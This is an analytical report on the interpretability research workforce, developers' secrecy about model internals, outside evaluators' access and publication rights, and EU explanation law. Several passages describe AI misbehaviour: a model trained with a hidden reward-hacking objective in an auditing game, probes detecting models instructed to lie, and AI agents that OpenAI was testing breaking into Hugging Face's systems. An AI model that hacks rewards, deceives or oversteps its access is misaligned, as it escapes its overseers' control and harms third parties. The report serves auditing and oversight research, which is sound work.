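Stephen McAleese published the most useful headcount in September 2025, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He used an AI research tool to find AI safety organisations, then visited their websites to estimate their full-time staff. He assigned each organisation to a single category, and those under interpretability have an estimated total of 122 people.

| Organisation | Estimated full-time staff |
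|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's university group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Five smaller groups | 18 |

McAleese assigned each organisation to a single category, which distorts this total. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are under miscellaneous work, so the total omits Nanda's whole team. OpenAI (15) and EleutherAI (5) are under language model safety. Including everyone at these three organisations would raise the total to 172, but many of them work on other things, and some of the 40 at Anthropic may too.

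The list also leaves out researchers who study model internals without calling it AI safety, a group that must include many academics. A commenter who works in academic safety research acknowledged that some employees of the listed organisations don't work on safety, but expected the people left out to outnumber them. The list counts Apart Research, a research non-profit, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. This doesn't affect the interpretability figure, but it suggests that all the numbers are rough.

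Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, which is consistent with a true number somewhat above McAleese's figure of 122. McAleese found that technical AI safety as a whole had grown by 21% a year. At that rate, the 122 would have become about 148 by September 2026, and hiring at well-funded companies such as Goodfire could have pushed the number higher.

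Few people in interpretability have been doing the work for long. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people can become some of the most experienced in a small, fast-growing field extremely quickly. Almost nobody has ten years' experience in mechanistic interpretability, so an organisation that asks for it will find very few qualified candidates.

### What employers ask for and pay

Interpretability researchers don't necessarily need formal qualifications. Nanda has no doctorate, and he tells applicants in his guide that hiring managers want evidence that is hard to fake, above all published research. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's four-month research fellowship, applicants don't need a PhD or earlier experience in machine learning, but they do need good Python skills and the ability to make progress on vaguely defined problems.

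In practice, a recommendation from someone the employer trusts may count for more. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. These employers gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. They thought little of ordinary academic references, which describe every student as brilliant. They also had trouble telling whether someone could work without close supervision after a three-month fellowship.

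The same unofficial guide lists a stipend of $3,850 a week for Anthropic's fellows, or about $200,000 a year. MATS paid its autumn fellows $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, plus housing, meals and travel. Both programs pay trainees, so a hospital or regulator hiring someone fully trained may have to offer more than $200,000. According to the guide, over 40% of Anthropic's first group of fellows stayed on as full-time staff, so the fellowship also lets the company assess potential hires.

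### What scarcity does

More than half of the 122 people in McAleese's interpretability category work at Anthropic or Goodfire. Researchers benefit from having better pay, large models and experienced colleagues in one place, but this concentration leaves fewer people to check the companies' claims. In an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Emma Hatheway (2026) argues that most researchers who could evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them. She gives no count, but McAleese's figures are consistent with her claim in the case of interpretability.

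Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that those who stay in academia often depend on companies for computing, which influences the questions they study. The training courses add to the outflow. ARENA reports that many of its May participants were doctoral students and postdocs who wanted to leave academia for AI safety. Some had backgrounds in epidemiology or neuroscience and could have been well suited to studying models in those fields.

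Public bodies recruit from the same small supply of people. McAleese estimated that the UK AI Security Institute had 50 people in technical safety work and 25 in governance. He listed 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, all under governance. These figures rest on his guesses about the share of each body's staff who work on safety, and an office listed under governance may still employ engineers. Even if a tenth of the European AI Office's 50 could trace a circuit, the office would have five people to examine every model on the European market.

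The British institute shows that a government can recruit specialists. Two of Nanda's former scholars lead research teams there, and MATS names one former scholar, Joseph Bloom, as the institute's head of Model Transparency. Seven more of Nanda's former scholars do interpretability research at leading AI companies. The institute's examiners may therefore have had the same mentor as researchers at the companies they examine, even though their employers differ. That probably makes both groups better at their jobs, but it also makes them more likely to overlook the same things.

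Teichman's interviews suggest that the main constraint is a shortage of senior people. Organisations told him they had money to hire juniors but nobody to supervise them, so they took only candidates who needed little supervision. A regulator starting from nothing has a worse version of this problem, because it has no specialist who could train a junior or even assess one.

The supervision takes few hours. Nanda meets each pair of scholars for an hour and a half a week. With eight scholars, that is six hours a week, or 72 hours over the 12-week programme. Each pair writes one paper, so a paper takes about 18 hours of meetings, not counting messages. Nanda helps to choose the problem, spots alternative explanations and tells people when to give up. He explains that this judgement takes hardly any time to use but years to acquire, because feedback is slow and unclear.

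Researchers call this judgement "taste", and very little of it is in print. A newcomer who reads the literature can't easily tell which methods experts no longer trust. Nanda wrote in September 2025 that the field was at the tail end of a fad for small improvements to sparse autoencoders, and that he often saw new people working on such outdated problems. He still recommends the autoencoders themselves as one tool among several. He also says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false. An expert can often guess which papers are likely to be wrong, but an auditor who has only the papers may build a test on one of them.

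### Coding agents and the entry bar

AI coding agents have made it much easier to start interpretability work. Nanda was struck by how much his scholars had improved within six months, and he attributes a good part of this to better language models. One scholar took a single day to build a working agent that compares two models. ARENA's participants also estimate that they would need less time to learn the material alone. Over three successive courses, their average estimate for the interpretability week fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then 2.4, even though ARENA had added new topics. The estimates came from different people and AI help may not be the cause, but a drop is what one would expect if language models had become better tutors.

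The employers Teichman interviewed, however, said that experienced engineers get far more out of AI tools because they notice and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody later has to rewrite it. The employers expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people to run experiments and that judgement will become more valuable. Teichman presents his findings as impressions from interviews, and many of the comments concern software engineering in general. MATS had not checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up.

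Both accounts are probably right, since they describe different thresholds. An agent can write the code for the happiness exercise in minutes, so more people can get a result. But if the agent includes the first token, the steering vector will mostly reflect prompt length, and the agent will still write a confident summary. Learners used to find some of these problems while writing and debugging the code themselves. Someone who only reads the summary has fewer chances to notice them, and AI agents have produced weak test plans in experiments, which suggests that they won't reliably catch such errors either.

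Lower skill requirements help exploratory work. A university group or a small company can now test ideas that once required a programmer, and a wrong lead wastes only a few hours. Mistakes matter more in an audit because someone will act on the answer, so an organisation with one experienced analyst and good tools is likely to do better than one with five novices and the same tools.

Over time, the employers' plans could also worsen the shortage of supervisors that Teichman found. Today's senior researchers learned to recognise bad results by producing many of them as juniors. If organisations hire fewer juniors because agents can run the experiments, fewer people will get that practice. Fellowships can replace some of it, but they also need mentors.

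## Why developers withhold model internals, and how outside examiners get access

The developers of the leading commercial models mostly keep the internals private, and even an experienced analyst can do little without access to them. Developers treat the internals as trade secrets mainly because training such a model is so expensive that a rival who obtained them would save a large sum.

In the European Union, Article 2(1) of Directive (EU) 2016/943 defines a trade secret as information that meets three conditions. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. Whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A combination of public parts can qualify if specialists don't know how the parts fit together.

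The table applies these conditions to a typical closed model. A court would look at what the particular company had done.

| | Secret? | Valuable because secret? | Weak point of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes, a copy is a working model | Few, if the company guards the files |
| Architecture | Only the exact configuration | To some extent | Outsiders can infer parts of it from outputs |
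| Training methods | Mostly | Yes, a rival could skip failed experiments | Staff take the knowledge to new jobs |
| Training data | The selection and mixture, but not public web pages | Yes | Models sometimes reproduce passages |

A model's weights clearly stop being a trade secret once the developer releases them for anyone to download, as Google does with Gemma, although the methods and data behind them may still qualify. The architecture is harder to classify. Textbooks describe the transformer, so a company can claim secrecy only for details such as the number of layers or its changes to the standard design.

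For training methods, it is often doubtful whether a company has met the condition of taking reasonable steps to keep them secret. It can lock up its code and have its staff sign confidentiality agreements, but engineers who leave will still remember which experiments failed.

Activations fit the definition less well. The numbers a model produces for one prompt have little value on their own, and a rival would want them for what they reveal about the other items in the table.

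### What activations and detailed outputs reveal

Charnock and colleagues point out that an examiner who receives the probabilities of possible next tokens may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, even without activations. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens calculates 100,000 scores at each step, but it calculates all of them from a list of perhaps a few thousand activations. The scores therefore can't all vary independently, and the number of independent ways they do vary reveals the length of the list, which an examiner with the activations could find by counting them.

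A rival could also use detailed outputs to train an imitation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites earlier work in which people used ordinary access to a model's outputs to transfer some of its abilities to another model, extract training data, and find prompts that defeat its safeguards. Activations would presumably make imitation easier, because the new model could learn from the intermediate steps as well as the answers. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a layer of 4,096 activations at 2 bytes each takes up 65,536 bits. Most of those bits would be useless to a rival, but they would still provide far more material to learn from than the token alone.

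Giving evaluators access also creates security risks, apart from the competitive ones. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get past them, and that this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked.

A trade secret is protected only while it stays secret. A patent holder, by contrast, publishes the invention and can still stop others from using it for a fixed period. If a newspaper publishes a company's training recipe, the company may be able to sue whoever leaked it, but once every competitor knows the recipe, it no longer meets the first condition in Article 2(1). Showing the recipe to one examiner who has signed a confidentiality contract doesn't end the protection, because the rest of the field still doesn't know it. A developer can therefore let examiners see a great deal and still have a strong reason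 to control what they publish.

### Closed findings and open models

This secrecy makes the best-known interpretability results hard to check. Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin depends on weights and a transcoder that outsiders don't have. Outsiders can study the published graphs, but they can't trace a new prompt or repeat the experiment in which the researchers swapped Texas for California. Researchers found the same two steps in Gemma-2-2B, which showed that the mechanism isn't peculiar to Haiku, but they couldn't check the claim about Haiku itself.

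Outsiders mostly study models they can download. Patel and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B for their automated graphs, Arora and colleagues traced neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and much recent work still uses GPT-2. Access is also a problem, though a milder one, for evaluators who test behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, lists its past assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It assessed OpenAI and Anthropic models in partnership with the companies, but three assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers release weights, had no company involvement.

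A finding about an open-weight model may not hold for a commercial one, which can differ in size, training and safeguards. Checking whether it does requires examining the commercial model, which takes the developer's permission unless a regulator such as the European Commission can demand access.

### An auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much such permission helps by giving a language model a hidden objective and challenging four teams to find it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed would score highly with reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher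 scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. It also exploited other errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

The four teams had three days to find the objective, and they did not know how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found it. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

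This result is only weak evidence that auditors need to see inside a model, though people often cite it as proof. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The three winning teams also received both the weights and the training data, so it's unclear how much each contributed. A team can find invented documents about reward models by searching the data, without using a sparse autoencoder, but a real model might have acquired a bad objective without any document that describes it.

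### How much access an auditor needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do an auditor's job. To separate the effects of access, queries and computing power, they varied how much of the audited model each probe had access to, how many queries it had to learn from, and its size, which they used as a proxy for computing power.

In the first of their three tasks, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people:

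gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a bank's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap in approval rates is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 tiny classifiers with gaps of various sizes. For reasonably large probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

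This makes sense because the gap between approval rates depends only on the model's outputs. If an auditor of the bank's model subtracts one rate from the other, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.10 with 100 randomly chosen applicants and by about 0.01 with 10,000. The auditor should therefore ask for more queries before asking for activations.

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats. When the auditor asks about one applicant, the developer returns the model's response to another, chosen so that the answer flips but still looks plausible. The researchers used 1,500 tiny classifiers. A probe given only the yes-or-no answer scored 0.50, the same as guessing, however much data and computing it had. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised this by 0.08 on average, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the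 input raised it by another 0.05, to about 0.69. That is well short of reliable, although probes with enough queries did better than the average.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models (a Mistral, a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe classified whether a reply was a lie. Its training examples came from models instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a lie counted only if the model normally got the answer right. The scores below are averages, and the 0.73 is the later score minus the reported improvement.

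| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and token probabilities | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts made up for most of the missing layer, and on the Mistral model, extra data could replace it entirely. Computing mattered less, since a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing can partly replace one another, and that an auditor who can't get one should negotiate for the others.

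Nearly all the benefit of access came from a single layer, the one nearest the output. The researchers also averaged that layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them to 256 numbers. A developer could do this on its own machines and hand over only those numbers, which would hide the model's width and most of what a rival might want. The auditor would then have to trust that the numbers were genuine. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers of activations convincingly is harder than faking an answer, but they tested only a hypothetical cheat who returned real activations from another input, not one who made the numbers up.

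These probes were also much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models had lied by picking a different answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and greater access made their results slightly worse, probably because a probe given more numbers learns the peculiarities of its training examples. Auditors usually worry about deception that nobody has examples of, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how well the probes would work in an audit.

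The study's charts also somewhat overstate the performance an auditor could expect, because they show the best of 64 training runs as measured on the test data, and an auditor with a new model doesn't know which run is best. Every method in the study is a probe, so the results don't show how much access an analyst needs to trace a mechanism.

### Interfaces, rooms and contracts

Developers have several ways to give examiners access to a model's internals without handing over the weights. They can offer a restricted interface that lets an examiner request particular activations or run certain tools while the model stays on the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use for sensitive systems, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an examiner opens, and permissions limited to what each person's role requires.

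A company can let screened, escorted visitors examine documents and code in a secure room on its premises. Charnock and colleagues note that such measures are routine elsewhere. These measures are less convenient for interpretability than for reading a safety report, because an analyst may need weeks of experiments and many chips.

Researchers are also working on secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that let an examiner test a model without seeing its internals or revealing the test questions to the developer. These still require everyone to be online at the same time, according to Charnock and colleagues, and privacy tools in general need to become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise what the company can't share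 directly.

Giving outside examiners access takes the developer's staff time as well as the examiners'. Someone has to build the interface, screen the examiners and answer their questions, and the employees who know enough to do this tend to be busy with the next model.

Nearly every arrangement also involves a confidentiality contract. Brundage and colleagues say that companies usually negotiate these contracts individually and that the public rarely sees the terms. METR (2026) is an exception. A note at the top of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol explains that METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model and its raw chain of thought, but the list of what it provided does not include activations.

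METR takes no payment for its assessments. But OpenAI had supplied the access, and its communications staff could still delay publication of the result.

### Six days at OpenAI

Outside access became more important in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed with the company beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from their report.

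The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Reuters reported in October that they had planned to stay for two days but made three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the earlier set. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that, apart from redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

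The evaluators also worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and they acknowledged that this affected their choices about drafting and redaction. Their admission is some of the best evidence available on how dependence on developers affects evaluators, because they made it while defending their own work.

Six days was also too short for three people to read the evidence. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes the three as saying they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More access would not have solved this problem without more time or more people.

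### Who decides what gets published

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

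In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Both companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would hamper interpretability work, because the field has so few experienced people that two laboratories may well want the same ones.

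Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

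These replies dispute part of the account but confirm that Anthropic wanted approval rights over some evaluators and that both companies wanted to remove confidential material. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Two days after the story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, desks, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

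The company is planning three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, with access like an employee's and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

Even METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The restriction on architecture matters most for interpretability. An examiner could still run a probe through tools that Anthropic provides, but probably could not build a transcoder without knowing how many layers the model has or how they connect.

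The first major test of these terms came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, which is why other researchers would want to see it.

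Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they could help other AI developers move faster. This is a better argument than commercial self-interest. If publishing a training method helps every competitor build more dangerous systems sooner, an evaluation meant to reduce risk could increase it. Anthropic also says some safety information would be useful to malicious actors. Brundage and colleagues, who want much stronger audits than companies now allow, agree that many details should stay confidential.

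But the company decides which details those are. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a laboratory regards as valuable property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge risk. The laboratories also choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

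More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. METR has also proposed that developers allow prompt publication and private interviews with staff. Evaluators can delay some disclosures and still be independent. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the research group Transluce commits to warning developers about serious flaws before going public where that is likely to reduce harm, but keeps its freedom to publish research on them.

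Brundage and colleagues propose that the public receive a summary or redacted report while company boards and, in some cases, regulators receive the full one. This would at least let someone other than the company's managers see the evidence, but it wouldn't help an outside researcher who wants to repeat the analysis.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The post sets out protocols for a secure on-site environment, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. According to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may, depending on the task, see saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical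 documentation, and talk to the staff responsible. The summary below also draws on statements reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Scope and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a wider assessment of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
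| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's statement gives the most detail about publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

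Those are reasonable protections for a report's honesty, but the limits on what the assessors can find out are more serious. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about the company is unlikely to make it.

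OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It also acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is less expansive than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and that Transluce won't be able to tell the public what it learns about models OpenAI uses only internally.

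Only Goodfire's task centres on interpretability, and it resembles a consulting job more than an audit. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform to examine OpenAI's models during training, so they should get access that outside interpretability researchers almost never have. They may well find and fix real faults, but Goodfire has an obvious interest in pleasing such a large customer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests that the company values its independence. Outsiders will not have the weights they would need to check what Goodfire publishes about these models.

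## Legal duties to explain and disclose, and the protection of trade secrets

When outside evaluators work under contract, the developer strongly influences what they see and publish. Legislation can let a court or public authority decide instead, and European law partly does so. People's entitlements vary a lot. In the table, the GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and the AI Act is its 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

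| Who receives the information | What the law entitles them to | What the company may withhold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person affected by a fully automated decision (GDPR) | An explanation of how the system used their data | Trade secrets and other people's data, but not everything | A data protection authority or court |
| A person affected by a high-risk AI system (AI Act) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Whatever other laws exempt | The organisation using the system, subject to complaints |
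| The European Commission (AI Act) | Documents and, if necessary, access to the model | Nothing merely because it is secret | The Commission |
| Firms that build on a model (AI Act) | Its capabilities and limits | Trade secrets | The developer, subject to complaints |
| The public in the EU (AI Act) | A summary of the training data | Details the official template doesn't ask for | The Commission |
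| The public in California | Safety documents and a summary of training data | Trade secrets in the safety documents | The developer, subject to enforcement |

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, referred to in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (case C-203/22), sets out the company's duties to her.

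Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide that information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, but the council decided that the company had already done enough, although it had supplied nothing new. She challenged that decision in another court, which asked the Court of Justice in 2022 what the law required.

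Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. But the refusal was evidently based on the opposite assessment, so the Viennese court suspected that the company's account was untrue.

That court had appointed an expert to list what CK should receive. The list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

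In February 2025 the Court of Justice chose a different standard. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, clearly enough for that person to understand which data it used. The judges derived this from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision. Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the whole algorithm, but it can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its calculations are complicated.

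The word "actually" matters because a clear explanation can still be false. The judges held that if the real assessment differed from the one described to CK, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real result.

The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. They left that decision to the Viennese court, so the judgment doesn't establish that such an explanation is enough in every case.

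### Who sees a claimed secret

When a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and can order full or partial disclosure, but it should not withhold everything from the applicant.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance, because the interests must be weighed in each case. Within two weeks, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the finance industry's association to point out the judgment.

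Companies can therefore no longer refuse to explain a decision just by claiming secrecy. But enforcing the right is slow. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the judgment, which then sent the case back to Vienna. The contract in dispute was worth €120 a year, so most people in CK's position would probably give up.

The procedure also depends on what the authority or court can understand. If the company uses a formula that adds up points, an official can repeat the calculation and check whether the company's explanation matches it. If the company hands over the weights of a neural network, the official can run the network and confirm the score, but that doesn't show whether a description of the network's "principles" is accurate.

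### If the score came from a deep network

Suppose that a company scores applicants with a deep neural network that uses 20 pieces of information about each person. It can list those 20 items easily, and it can then look for changes that would have led to approval. If f is the network, x the applicant's data and t the pass mark, it looks for

the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) ≥ t

The applicant in this invented example needs a score of 0.50.

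| Change to the application | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
| Income of €27,000 instead of €24,000 | 0.48 |
| Two more years at the same address | 0.49 |
| Both of those changes | 0.51 |
| Debts of €2,500 instead of €4,000 | 0.51 |
| A different postcode | 0.54 |

The company could tell the applicant that smaller debts would have led to approval. It can give this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, without knowing what happens inside the network. If the company tries ten alternative values for each of the 20 inputs, it needs 200 runs to test every change to one input and 19,000 to test every change to two at once. An ordinary computer can finish these runs in seconds if the network is small.

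The explanation is accurate, because the company has run the network on the changed data. But "closest" has no single meaning when one change is in euros and another is in years, so the company can choose among several accurate explanations. In this example it could mention the debts and leave out the postcode, which might be a proxy for ethnicity, and the applicant would have no way of knowing. An official who could submit applications to the network would quickly find the effect of the postcode, so in this case more queries are more useful than access to activations.

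The company could add SHAP scores, although correlated inputs make them unreliable. If it uses a language model, prompting the model to explain its decision would be a risky way to meet the Court's standard, because the applicant could get a plausible account of a procedure that nobody applied. CK seems to have received a similar account.

Counterfactuals are also harder to find when a language model reads an applicant's bank statements. Suppose the statements contain 2,000 tokens and the model has 8 billion parameters. Deleting each token in turn takes 2,000 runs, which would cost about 10 cents at the H100 price used earlier. Deleting every possible pair takes about 2 million runs and would cost nearly $100 per applicant. The results would be hard to use, because no customer could have submitted a statement with random gaps. Changing meaningful facts, such as the rent or salary, would make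 more sense, but someone has to decide which facts to test.

The judgment doesn't require a company to trace circuits. A counterfactual may well be enough for an individual applicant, and it takes very little time to produce compared with the eight hours or so an expert might need to trace one answer. Internal analysis would be more useful for a question that counterfactuals can't easily settle, such as whether the model infers an applicant's nationality from where they shop. The company could also avoid the problem by using a formula simple enough to read, if it predicts defaults well enough.

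### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 15 guarantees an explanation only for decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank may argue that it doesn't apply when a loan officer reads a score and signs the refusal. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap by covering decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even when a person makes the final decision. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

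That person can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR.

How much detail Article 86 requires is open to argument. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should guide its interpretation, because Article 86 and the law interpreted in that judgment both use the word "meaningful" and are both meant to help people exercise other rights. BEUC wants explanations detailed enough for someone to recognise a breach of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight, and then complain. It fears that the right could become purely formal without clear guidelines.

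BEUC's argument about purpose is persuasive, but a company can reply that the wording of Article 86 requires less. A bank could describe a system's "role" by explaining that a score below 0.50 leads to a manual review, and the "main elements" by listing the score, the debts and the income. The applicant would still not know how the system had used the debts to calculate the score.

The start date is uncertain too. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's markup of the Act, shows the changes EU legislators made in July 2026. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and the listed exceptions don't mention Article 86, so on a literal reading the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk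 AI system rules* (2026) gives the leasing industry the same date. A deployer can therefore argue that no system falls under Article 86 before then, and this seems the more likely outcome in practice.

Some systems could remain exempt for much longer. For high-risk systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start, Article 111 applies the Act to operators only if the systems' designs later change significantly. A bank that adopts a scoring system early in 2027 and keeps its design unchanged could therefore avoid Article 86 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs do not change.

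### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission has much stronger powers than any applicant, but they concern general-purpose models, such as the large language models that other companies build on. It exercises these powers through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. In its request, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

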